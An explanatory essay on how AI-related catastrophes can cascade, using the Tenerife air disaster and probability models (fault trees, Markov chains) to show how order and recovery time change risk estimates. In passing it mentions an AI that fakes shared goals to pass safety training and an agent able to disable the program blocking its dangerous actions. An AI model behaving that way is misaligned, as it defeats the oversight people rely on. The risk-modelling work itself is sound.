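# How one AI risk can trigger another: cascades, order and timing in catastrophic outcomes

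## What it means for one risk to trigger another

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often consider each danger separately, such as a cyberattack on the power supply, an engineered pandemic, a war, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Some argue that this leaves out a large part of the problem, because one event may cause another or weaken people's defences shortly before another arrives. The chance and size of a catastrophe then depend on what happens first and how fast people recover. *Compound existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines the term as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, none of which need threaten humanity's survival by itself. In the entry's example, climate change raises tension between countries, and the tension sets off a race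 to build AI.

Nobody has seen such a sequence run to its end. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) illustrates the idea with a much smaller disaster from aviation.

### Tenerife, 27 March 1977

At 12:30 that day a bomb exploded in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria in the Canary Islands. The airport closed after warnings of a second bomb, and many flights landed instead at Los Rodeos, on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Two of them were Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from the American airline Pan Am. Las Palmas reopened at 15:00, according to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, but the Pan Am crew could not leave because the KLM jet was blocking their way. Reboarding the KLM passengers and refuelling the jet took almost two hours.

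Los Rodeos has a taxiway parallel to its runway, but parked aircraft blocked it that afternoon, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes what followed. The KLM jet went to the far end and turned round, with the Pan Am jet some way behind it. Seventeen minutes before the crash, visibility on the runway was two to three kilometres. Low cloud came down, and 12 minutes later visibility was 300 metres and the controllers could see neither aircraft. The Pan Am crew missed the exit the tower had assigned them. Two radio messages, one telling KLM to stand by and one reporting that Pan Am was still on the runway, overlapped and were hard to make out in the KLM cockpit. At 17:06 the KLM jet, which had begun its takeoff without clearance, hit the Pan Am jet. The crash killed 583 people, and 61 survived.

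In engineering, a barrier is anything that stops an error from turning into an accident, such as a separate taxi route. Taking off without clearance is always a serious error, but on an empty runway it would probably have killed nobody. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say the collision was possible only because the bombing had caused congestion, which had removed the barrier.

The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, names the KLM captain's decision as the fundamental cause. It lists the congestion as a contributing factor and says the bomb contributed but was not a "direct factor". The two accounts are compatible because the investigators wanted to know who had made the error, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted to know what had to be in place for the error to kill. But an event can be necessary for a disaster without making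 it likely. The bomb did not make a collision likely, since three other aircraft parked ahead of the KLM jet had already left without colliding.

The bomb opened a *window of vulnerability*, a period after one event during which another is more likely or more harmful. At Los Rodeos, a pilot's error was probably both. It was more harmful because the barrier was gone, and perhaps more likely because the long delay was pushing the KLM crew towards a legal limit on their working hours. The window also outlasted the closure that caused it. Las Palmas had reopened two hours before the aircraft collided, but Los Rodeos had not yet returned to normal.

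A *trigger* is a short event that sets off a failure in a system already able to fail. Different failures in the same disaster can have different triggers. For example, the bomb triggered the disruption at Los Rodeos, and the premature take-off triggered the collision.

### Four patterns that look alike

When several bad things happen close together, one may have led to another, as people tend to say. There are also three other possibilities, and Tenerife has a little of each.

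A *cascade* is a sequence of harmful events in which an earlier event causes a later one or makes it more likely. For example, a bomb can divert flights to another airport, where the congestion forces planes to taxi on the runway. In the case of AI, a cyberattack could let a disease outbreak spread the following month by disabling the agency that would have contained it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn of a more ordinary case, in which an organisation stores its plan for a power cut on computers that would lose power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a longer cascade in which an AI race worsens relations between states, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to attack another system of autonomous weapons. This sequence is possible, but describing it does not show how probable any of the steps are.

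A *common cause* makes several things fail together without any of them causing the others to fail. The bomb put both 747s on the same crowded airfield, and neither aircraft had brought the other there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a clearer example, in which a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail together is higher than one in a billion, because the failures are not independent. A single fire in the hall can destroy all three valves, and the maintenance crew can repeat the same mistake on each of them.

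AI easily creates common causes, since a few models now serve hospitals, banks and schools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models single points of failure, because a fault in one can appear at the same time in every application built on it. Someone wrongly rejected by one company's software would normally try another company, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that this helps far less when both companies use the same model. Safety measures have the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a set of techniques for keeping AI systems safe, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of overall failure is still 10%, however many techniques a developer uses.

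Buying from different suppliers may not remove a common cause of failure. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a study of AI agents in financial markets, in which two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. The study covers only one setting, and the result could differ for other tasks.

A *coincidence* is two or more independent events that happen to occur together. The cloud at Los Rodeos was unrelated to the bomb, though the delay kept two aircraft on the ground until the cloud arrived. Similarly, an AI company might suffer a theft of its models in the same week as an unrelated earthquake. A coincidence can still do harm, since the earthquake could tie up officials who would otherwise be dealing with the theft. But because the theft did not make the earthquake more likely, a forecaster who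 treats the pair as a causal chain will expect too many such pairs in future.

It can be hard to tell which pattern one is looking at. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, chatbots from three rival companies, all failed at once. Tiwari (2026) counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone in *Global AI Blackout*. Outages are common, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three services to go down together. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies had identified no common cause, which left open whether the services shared a hidden dependency or failed together by coincidence.

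If three chatbot services were each down a hypothetical 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. Much more shared downtime than that would suggest a link. The link could be busy hours that strain all three services at once, or it could be a cascade, in which users locked out of one chatbot move to the next and overload it. The overlap alone cannot show which. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point about infrastructure that a shared weakness and a failure that spreads from one service to another can occur together, but that correlation by itself does not demonstrate a cascade.

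A *stress*, finally, is a slow pressure that weakens a system before a trigger occurs. Three months before the Tenerife crash, the Netherlands tightened its limits on flight crews' working hours. Captains could no longer extend a shift at their discretion, and they risked a fine, prison or the loss of their licence if they broke the limit. Lawmakers meant the rule to keep crews rested, and on a normal day it may well have done so, but after hours of delay it gave a captain a reason to hurry.

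The candidates in AI are mostly gradual social changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power, the erosion of people's ability to know what is true, and enfeeblement, the loss of skills that people have handed over to machines. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system for ten years and its staff forget how to work without it. Nothing visibly goes wrong until the system fails for a day, and patients die in an outage that the hospital could once have coped with easily. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls catastrophes that build up in this way "accumulative" and those that arrive in a single abrupt event "decisive". Other writers use the word "polycrisis" for several crises so entangled that they do more harm together than they would separately.

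Separating the patterns is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Cutting the connection between two systems can stop a cascade, but it doesn't fix a flaw they share. A faster emergency service helps after a trigger occurs, but it does little for skills that have been fading for a decade.

### Rates, recovery and the size of a catastrophe

To say that one event makes another "more likely" is vague until it comes with a period of time. The *hazard rate* supplies one. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a very short interval Δ starting at time t:

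h(t) = P(the event happens between t and t + Δ, given that it has not happened before t) / Δ

*Recovery time* is how long a system takes to regain its normal strength after a shock. It often determines how long the window of vulnerability lasts, but not always, because parts of a society can recover at different speeds. A country may restore its electricity in a week but take a generation to restore trust in government. Disaster policy already treats speed as part of resilience. The United Nations definition, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, includes recovering "in a timely and efficient manner".

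In an invented example, a disaster normally has a hazard rate of 2% a year, and an earlier shock raises the rate to 10% a year until society recovers. With a constant rate h and a window of length w, the chance that the disaster falls inside the window is 1 − e^(−hw). That chance is about 5% if recovery takes six months and about 26% if it takes three years. At the normal rate, the chances over the same periods would be roughly 1% and 6%. So even if nobody can prevent the first shock or make its aftermath less dangerous, recovering in six months instead of three years removes most of the extra danger.

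A *global catastrophe* is a loss of life and well-being on a global scale; a common threshold is the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The step from the first to the second is large. Sienicki and Sienicki count three ways a global catastrophe could become existential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They insist that each needs its own argument. People live in many places and adapt, so a financial crash or a regional war does not lead to extinction just because it is severe. A failure to recover within a limited period also does not prove that recovery is impossible.

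Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given danger causes extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g is the probability that it then grows to global scale despite people's response, and e is the probability that it then ends in extinction. An earlier disaster might raise all three. For illustration, if it doubled each of them, the next danger would be eight times as likely to end in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model interactions between risks, but they argue that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone.

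### Which "risk", and what the evidence has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five technical senses of "risk", among them an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Only events and their causes can trigger anything, so "risk" here means a possible harmful event, and the last two senses are called "probability" and "expected harm". Without this distinction, "risks compound" could mean that one disaster causes another, or only that several small probabilities add up to a larger one, as they do even when the risks are independent.

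With that settled, do sequence and timing change the estimated danger from AI, or only the way people describe it?

Calling a catastrophe a cascade could easily change only its description, not its estimated probability. Someone could estimate the probability of a fatal runway collision by dividing the number of past collisions by the number of flights. That count would already include the Tenerife collision, so explaining how a bomb led to it would not raise the estimate. Similarly, an expert who gives an overall probability of an AI catastrophe this century may already have included cascades, in which case adding more for them would count them twice.

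There is a mathematical version of this worry. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the losses in different domains, measured in the same units and with nothing counted twice. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the expected value of their sum equals the sum of their expected values:

E[L₁ + L₂ + …] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + …

This is true whether or not the losses are independent. So if "danger" means expected harm, and the estimate for each part is correct, a link between the parts does not change the total.

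Estimates of each risk made in isolation leave out how causal links change the individual losses. For example, an estimate of pandemic deaths that assumes working hospitals is wrong if a cyberattack has just shut them down. Links also change the probability that several severe losses happen together, even when the expected total stays the same. That matters a great deal if civilisation might collapse beyond some level of damage, and much less if the losses simply add up.

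The effect can also be good. After the crash, the Spanish investigators recommended that controllers leave the word "take-off" out of route clearances, so that pilots could not mistake them for permission to take off. A disaster that people survive may lower the hazard rate of the next, and a frightening but limited accident with AI might do the same. Showing that order and timing raise the estimated danger requires evidence that the first event raises the hazard rate of the second or makes it more harmful, that this effect lasts long enough to matter, and that the original estimate had not already allowed for it.

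## What the formula for independent risks leaves out

A forecaster who has a list of separate dangers and wants a single total usually starts with a formula that assumes the dangers have nothing to do with each other. Let p₁ be the probability that the first disaster happens within some period, say this century, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on up to pₙ. The chance of avoiding the first disaster is 1 − p₁. Two events are *independent* if learning that one of them happened would not change the probability of the other. When all n disasters are independent, the chance of avoiding every one is the product of the separate chances:

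P(none) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Every other future contains at least one disaster, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

With ten independent risks of 5% each, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. Adding the ten figures gives 50%, which is too high because it counts a future with two disasters twice. The difference almost disappears when the risks are small. Ten risks of 0.1% add up to 1%, and the formula gives only slightly less.

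A version of the same rule applies to hazard rates. Webster (2018), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, shows that if a system can fail by several independent routes, its overall hazard rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Ten independent dangers, each with a rate of 0.5% a year, therefore have a combined rate of 5% a year. Webster's main interest is cancer, which can start in any of a great many cells, but the derivation applies equally to a car or a civilisation.

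### Who uses it, and for what

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) use the product to work out how a society should divide a fixed budget among several existential risks, which they assume are independent. They multiply survival chances because once one existential catastrophe has happened, it matters much less whether the others happen too.

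Because the formula multiplies the chances of surviving each danger, a small improvement against the worse danger can do more good than a large improvement against the other, which most people find odd. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (0.09 × 0.40), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). In one experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three disasters. On average, they spread the money more evenly than the formula recommends and gave too little weight to how bad the odds already were.

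But that recommendation depends on the risks being independent. If the first disaster tends to set off the second, money spent on preventing the first also gives some protection against the second, so the best way to divide the budget changes.

Forecasters of AI risk multiply probabilities in two ways. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model *disjunctive* if any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, and *conjunctive* if disaster requires all of them. Its conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, which has six conditions. Its disjunctive example comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes above 90% in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*.

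In either kind of model, the estimate can depend heavily on the length of the list. Forty-five independent risks of 5% each give a 90% chance that at least one occurs, but if all forty-five describe the same failure, the chance is still 5%. A long list of necessary conditions can likewise make a conjunctive estimate too low if a forecaster multiplies their probabilities as though the conditions were independent, when they tend to hold together.

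*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that researchers typically treat existential risks as nearly independent. It cites Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* as an example because Ord breaks the danger down by hazard. Such a breakdown need not assume independence. A table can assign each catastrophe to exactly one hazard and still allow for links between hazards, but the layout makes those links easy to forget.

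### What independence rules out

The formula's only assumption is that the risks are independent, but that is a strong assumption. It means that no disaster makes another more likely, for example by weakening the defences against it. It also means that no disaster removes the chance of another, as a war might if it destroyed the factories that make advanced AI chips.

The formula also leaves out the order of events, because multiplying the factors in any order gives the same product. It leaves out recovery too, because each p is only the probability that something happens during the period. A country that repairs its hospitals in a month therefore gets the same total as one that takes twenty years.

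Dropping independence can move the answer in either direction. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose each has a probability of 10%. Those two figures leave the chance of both happening open, and it can lie anywhere from zero to 10%:

| How A and B are related | At least one happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Always occur together | 10% | 10% |
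| Never occur together | 20% | 0% |

*Positive dependence* means that the events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and *negative dependence* means that they do so less often. If each disaster's own probability stays the same, positive dependence lowers the chance of at least one disaster and raises the chance of both. It therefore reduces the danger if one disaster is enough to do the damage that matters, and increases it if it takes two.

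For the ten risks of 5%, the chance that at least one happens is between 5%, if they always occur together, and 50%, if no two ever do. The figure of 40% for independent risks is near the top of that range. The chance that all ten happen is about one in ten trillion if they are independent, but one in twenty if they always occur together. Wrongly assuming independence therefore distorts the estimated chance that all ten happen far more than the estimated chance that at least one does.

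Safety engineering mostly deals with the first kind of estimate, because engineers use several protections in the hope that at least one works. In the example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where each technique fails 10% of the time, ten techniques with independent failures would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing. But if there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every technique at once, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure.

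The same paper compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general ways they might fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are three of the cheaper techniques, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. An AI that pretended to share its trainers' goals, for instance, might get past all three. Combining debate between AI systems in front of a human judge with changes to a model's internal representations looks better, because the weaknesses of these two techniques mostly differ. The comparison, which the paper describes as exploratory, rests on theoretical judgement and includes no measured failure rates. It gives a good reason to doubt the figure of one in ten billion, but it doesn't show how much closer the true figure is to one in ten.

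Negative dependence is easier to overlook. Extinction can happen only once, so ten extinction risks can't occur together in the ordinary sense, and their total depends on what each 5% means. If it means the chance that a danger would kill everyone if nothing else did so first, and the dangers are otherwise independent, the product formula applies and the total is 40%. If it means the chance that a danger will be the actual cause of extinction, the ten outcomes are mutually exclusive and their chances add up to 50%. Two forecasters could therefore publish identical tables but disagree about the total risk by ten percentage points.

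A milder disaster can also hinder another one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic might happen to make a malicious attack harder to carry out. The same restrictions might slow research on a treatment and so make the pandemic itself more dangerous, which means one measure can create dependence in both directions.

### A worked example with a window

Timing and order matter when one event can change the rate of another. In a purely illustrative example, event A is a cyberattack that disables a country's disease surveillance, and event B is an outbreak serious enough to overwhelm its hospitals. Over ten years, each has a baseline hazard rate of 2% a year. The first attack raises the outbreak rate tenfold, to 20% a year, until officials restore surveillance two years later. Either event can happen more than once, but for simplicity, later attacks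 don't change the outbreak rate.

The chance of at least one attack during the decade is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10), or 18.1%. If attacks had no effect on outbreaks, the chance of an outbreak in the two years after an attack would be 1 − e^(−0.02 × 2), or 3.9%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.7% that an attack occurs and an outbreak follows within two years.

At the raised rate, the chance of an outbreak in those two years is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 2), or 33%, and the chance of the whole sequence rises to about 6%. If officials can repair the system in one year instead of two, the chance of an outbreak before the repair is finished falls to 18.1%. The chance of the sequence then falls to about 3.3%, even though an attack is just as likely and the outbreak rate is still ten times higher until the system is repaired.

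These figures are slightly too high because the calculation uses the full window even when the attack comes in the ninth or tenth year, so it includes a few outbreaks that happen after the decade ends. Counting only outbreaks within the ten years lowers 0.7%, 6% and 3.3% to about 0.6%, 5.5% and 3.1%.

The chance that an outbreak is followed by an attack within two years is still about 0.7%, because this example assumes that outbreaks do not make attacks more likely. In reality they might, if attackers took advantage of a distracted government, and this sequence would then need its own multiplier.

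The effect on the decade as a whole is less obvious. With a two-year window and the clock stopped at ten years, the chances are:

| During the ten years | Attacks have no effect on outbreaks | An attack raises the outbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack | 18% | 18% |
| At least one outbreak | 18% | 22% |
| At least one of either | 33% | 33% |
| Both, in either order | 3.3% | 7.4% |

The third row does not change because both rates stay at their normal level until the first event happens, so a link that begins only after an attack cannot affect whether there is a first event. If either event would end civilisation by itself, the link adds nothing to the danger, because there is nobody left for the second event to harm. Triggers matter when people survive the first event but the second, or the two together, does harm that they cannot undo. Elga and colleagues study catastrophes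 that are each final, the case in which the order of events matters least.

The table also shows that the independent formula gives wrong answers even when the figures for each danger are accurate. With 18% for attacks and 22% for outbreaks, the formula gives a 36% chance of at least one, when the true figure is 33%, and a 4% chance of both, when the true figure is 7.4%. A forecaster who relied on it would slightly overestimate the chance of at least one, but would miss nearly half of the cases in which a country has to deal with both.

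Webster considers disasters such as mudslides, which are much more likely after a wildfire has stripped a hillside. Two events can happen in only two orders, but the number of orders grows quickly as events are added. If a system fails only once three parts have failed, and the order affects the later failures, there are six possible orders. For ten parts there are more than 3.6 million. Webster combines the orders by multiplying the chances of surviving each one, as though they were independent. This is not strictly right, because the parts can fail in only one order, but the error is negligible when every order is improbable. Modellers have less to calculate if one order is far more likely than the rest, as when nearly all mudslides follow fires. Otherwise they need something more compact, such as a Markov chain, which tracks what state a system is in, or a branching ratio, the average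 number of further events that one event directly triggers.

### Three layers of defence

A product can also describe how a single danger unfolds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use p = c × g × e, which multiplies the chances that prevention (c), response (g) and resilience (e) fail. These failures need not be independent, as long as g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once the catastrophe is global.

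One reason for the condition is to avoid counting prevention twice. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and a 2% chance of causing a global one. Then c is 10%, and g is 20% because one catastrophe in five becomes global. A forecaster who uses 2% for g has already allowed for the chance that prevention succeeds. Multiplying by c allows for it again and makes the final answer ten times too small.

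The other reason is that the defences may be weak in the same places. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly governed. In the well-governed world each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, and in the badly governed one each fails 50% of the time. (Both figures are far too high for any real danger, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) On average each layer fails 30% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 6.3%, because multiplying within each world gives 0.1% and 12.5%, and 6.3% is the average of those two.

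Multiplying the three averages gives the wrong answer because a failure of prevention is evidence that the world is the badly governed one. Most catastrophes begin in that world, so once one has begun, the chance that response also fails is 43% rather than 30%. If response fails and the catastrophe becomes global, the chance that resilience fails too is 48%. Multiplying 30%, 43% and 48% gives the correct 6.3%, apart from rounding. In this example, poor government is a common cause of all three failures, and no layer damages another. If the catastrophe also wrecked the agencies meant to respond to it, the conditional figures would be higher still.

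Such figures are hard to estimate. Someone judging how well governments would contain a dangerous AI system may picture today's agencies on an ordinary working day, but the estimate needs to describe the agencies that would exist after prevention had failed, perhaps during a war or with their computers compromised. An exercise run in calm conditions doesn't measure how well agencies would perform in those circumstances.

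Halving any one factor halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest comparing how many times the same money could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because an impact big enough to be a catastrophe would probably be global. Money spent on response would therefore be largely wasted, and would be better spent on prevention and resilience. But this advice ignores interactions between the layers. Where the layers share a weakness, fixing it may reduce the risk more than halving any single factor. In the invented example, ensuring good government would cut the risk from 6.3% to 0.1%.

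They treat such weaknesses separately, as *underlying risk factors*. A regional war, for example, may never threaten extinction itself, but it can weaken defences against many dangers at once by making governments less willing to cooperate. A formula that only multiplies extinction risks together leaves out such a war.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Someone persuaded by all this may want to correct an existing estimate upwards to allow for cascades. Whether that is right depends on what the estimate already contains. Outbreaks can happen with or without an earlier attack, so the total probability of an outbreak has two parts:

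P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

The first part includes every outbreak that an attack triggers, along with some that would have happened anyway. A complete estimate of P(B) therefore includes the cascade, even if the forecaster never thought about cyberattacks.

In the example with the window, the chance of an outbreak during the decade was 18% if attacks had no effect and 22% if they did. A forecaster might arrive at 22% by counting past outbreaks, some of which followed attacks. A colleague who then adds four percentage points for cascades, making 26%, counts the triggered outbreaks twice.

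Misapplying a multiplier can cause a larger error. The link made an attack followed by an outbreak within two years more than eight times as likely. But most outbreaks in the example have nothing to do with an attack, and applying that multiplier to the whole 22% would give a probability above 100%. With smaller numbers, the same mistake would give a believable answer and might go unnoticed.

If the forecaster was instead asked for the chance of an outbreak assuming everything else stays normal, the answer would be 18%, and leaving out the cascade would make the total too low. Whether experts' published figures include triggered cases depends on what they had in mind when they answered. When nobody can find out, it is safer to rebuild the estimate for B from two figures, one for outbreaks that would happen anyway and another for those that an attack adds.

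Double counting can also happen without a multiplier, when a forecaster sorts risks by cause. Suppose a table gives 3% for engineered pandemics and 2% for cyberattacks, and both figures include the same 1% for sequences in which a cyberattack lets an engineered pandemic spread. The rows add up to 5%, but the total risk is only 4%. Each row is defensible by itself as a measure of how much the risk would fall if that cause were removed, since stopping either the attack or the pathogen would prevent the disasters counted in both rows. But these reductions need not add up to the total risk.

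One scenario in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is hard to classify for this reason. A conventional war becomes a nuclear war, the survivors never rebuild, and much later they die in another catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the extinction under war, because war removed the ability to recover. A specialist in the later catastrophe could just as reasonably count it under that risk, and adding the two specialists' figures together would then count the same deaths twice.

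## Models that include order and time

Engineers, statisticians and climate scientists use some models that account for order and recovery time, which the formula for independent risks leaves out. Each improvement requires more numbers, though, and most of those numbers are missing for AI.

### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for AI. It starts with a company releasing a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor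 disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals adapt the model 50% of the time, defences then miss the attack 20% of the time, and a missed attack compromises infrastructure 5% of the time. The chance of the worst path is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier steps, so the 20% is the chance that defences fail against criminals who have already adapted the model.

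A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Engineers often use an event tree to lay out the sequence of an accident and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system fails along the way. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the two methods. They work best when people can list in advance the important ways a system might fail, which is far easier for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system.

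An event tree includes order but not time, so the phishing example gives 0.5% whether the attack takes a day or a year. An ordinary fault tree includes neither, and its AND gate gives the same result whichever of two failures comes first. Engineers who need to model order use a *dynamic fault tree*, whose *priority-AND gate* is triggered only if the failures happen in a set order.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) alongside a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. If the blocking program breaks before the agent attempts something dangerous, the attempt succeeds. If the attempt comes first, the program blocks it and engineers shut the agent down, so a later breakdown does no harm. Suppose also that each event has a 10% chance of happening in a given month, independently and at the same constant rate. Both happen in 1% of months, but the breakdown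 comes first in only half of those, so the monthly chance of harm is 0.5%. An ordinary AND gate, which ignores order, would give 1%.

Dynamic fault trees also have a gate for a trigger that makes other parts fail at once, which would suit an agent able to switch off the blocking program. To use these gates, analysts need to know how failures are spread over time, since a monthly probability alone doesn't show which of two failures is likely to come first. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019), in its review of related work, describes a method that extracts "minimum cut sequences" from such a tree, which are the shortest ordered lists of failures that bring a system down. Gleirscher's own framework for autonomous robots is mainly qualitative.

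### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run between variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. It handles common causes more easily than a tree does. In the earlier example of well and badly governed worlds, arrows would run from the quality of government to prevention, response and resilience. The network would give the correct 6.3% chance that all three fail. It also automates reasoning backward from a failure of prevention to the quality of government.

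The arrows need not follow the order of events, however. For any two events,

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

A modeller can start with either event and calculate the same probability that both happen. A network of conditional probabilities may contain no information about which event happens first or how long its effects last.

Jackson and colleagues describe two further problems. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent an AI race that worsens relations between states, which then intensifies the race. Modellers can work around this by copying the network for each year and drawing arrows from one year to the next, but this needs many more probabilities. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, unless the modeller assumes a simple rule for combining them.

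### Markov chains and the chance of recovering in time

A *Markov chain* describes a system by the state it is in and its chances of moving to other states. The version here runs in continuous time, so each possible move has a rate. Imagine a society with three states: normal, strained and catastrophic. While it is strained, it recovers at rate r and falls into catastrophe at rate c. The chance that neither has happened after time t is e^(−(c + r)t), and the chance of catastrophe in the next short interval dt is then c dt. Adding up over all times gives

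P(catastrophe before recovery) = ∫₀^∞ c e^(−(c + r)t) dt = c/(c + r)

With c = 0.05 a year and r = 0.5 a year, the chance is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If recovery takes four years on average instead of two, r halves and the chance rises to 0.05/0.30, or 17%. The earlier formula for a window of fixed length, 1 − e^(−hw), gives similar results for recoveries that take exactly two or four years (9.5% and 18%). The Markov chain allows the recovery time to vary and can also model the society through many shocks.

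Suppose shocks push the society from normal to strained at a rate of 0.1 a year. A strained period then begins about every 12 years, and on average one in eleven of these periods ends in catastrophe, so the average wait for a catastrophe is 130 years. The table shows how changing one rate affects the results when the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance that a strained period ends in catastrophe | Average wait for a catastrophe |
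|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 130 years |
| Recovery half as fast | 17% | 80 years |
| Recovery twice as fast | 5% | 230 years |
| Shocks half as frequent | 9% | 240 years |
| Catastrophe rate under strain halved | 5% | 250 years |

In this example, doubling the speed of recovery helps almost as much as halving the number of shocks, but only because recovery is usually much faster than catastrophe. If the two rates were equal, doubling the recovery rate would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 50% to 33%.

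In a Markov chain, the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state, not on how long the system has been in it. The model therefore gives a country that has been strained for ten years the same chance of recovering next month as one that became strained yesterday, which is often wrong. At Tenerife, the pressure to hurry probably grew as the KLM crew came closer to their legal limit on working hours. A modeller could account for elapsed time by splitting "strained" into an early and a late state with different rates.

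Estimating the rates is harder. Records of past shocks can give some idea of how often they occur and how long recovery takes, but there are no records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate c. The result depends heavily on c. If c is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.5 a year, the chance in the example could be anything from 1% to 50%. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that slow recovery is dangerous than to any particular estimate of the danger.

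### Three failures in six orders

A Markov chain that tracks the order of events needs a separate state for every order, so it quickly becomes very large as the number of events grows. Webster instead treats each order as a separate route to failure, with its own probability. For three failures A, B and C, the route ABC is a wait for A before B or C has happened, then a wait for B given A, then a wait for C given both. The time to complete the route is the sum of the three waits.

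When the rates μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ along a route are constant and low, the chance of completing it by time t is approximately

μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × t³ / 6

For example, let A be a cyberattack, B a disease outbreak and C a food shortage, each with a normal rate of 1% a year. An attack makes an outbreak ten times as likely from then on, and an outbreak does the same for a shortage. The chances that all three happen within one year are:

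| Order | Rates along the route | Chance per million |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, outbreak, shortage | 1%, 10%, 10% | 16.7 |
| Attack, shortage, outbreak | 1%, 1%, 10% | 1.7 |
| Outbreak, attack, shortage | 1%, 1%, 10% | 1.7 |
| Outbreak, shortage, attack | 1%, 10%, 1% | 1.7 |
| Shortage, attack, outbreak | 1%, 1%, 10% | 1.7 |
| Shortage, outbreak, attack | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.2 |

The total probability is about 23 in a million, compared with one in a million if the events had no effect on each other. One order of events accounts for about 70% of it. If the figures were right, a government could remove most of the danger by breaking either link in that sequence.

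Because the formula contains t³, a three-step route with low rates and no repairs is about 270 times as likely to be completed in the tenth year as in the first. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, since the early steps may already have happened unnoticed.

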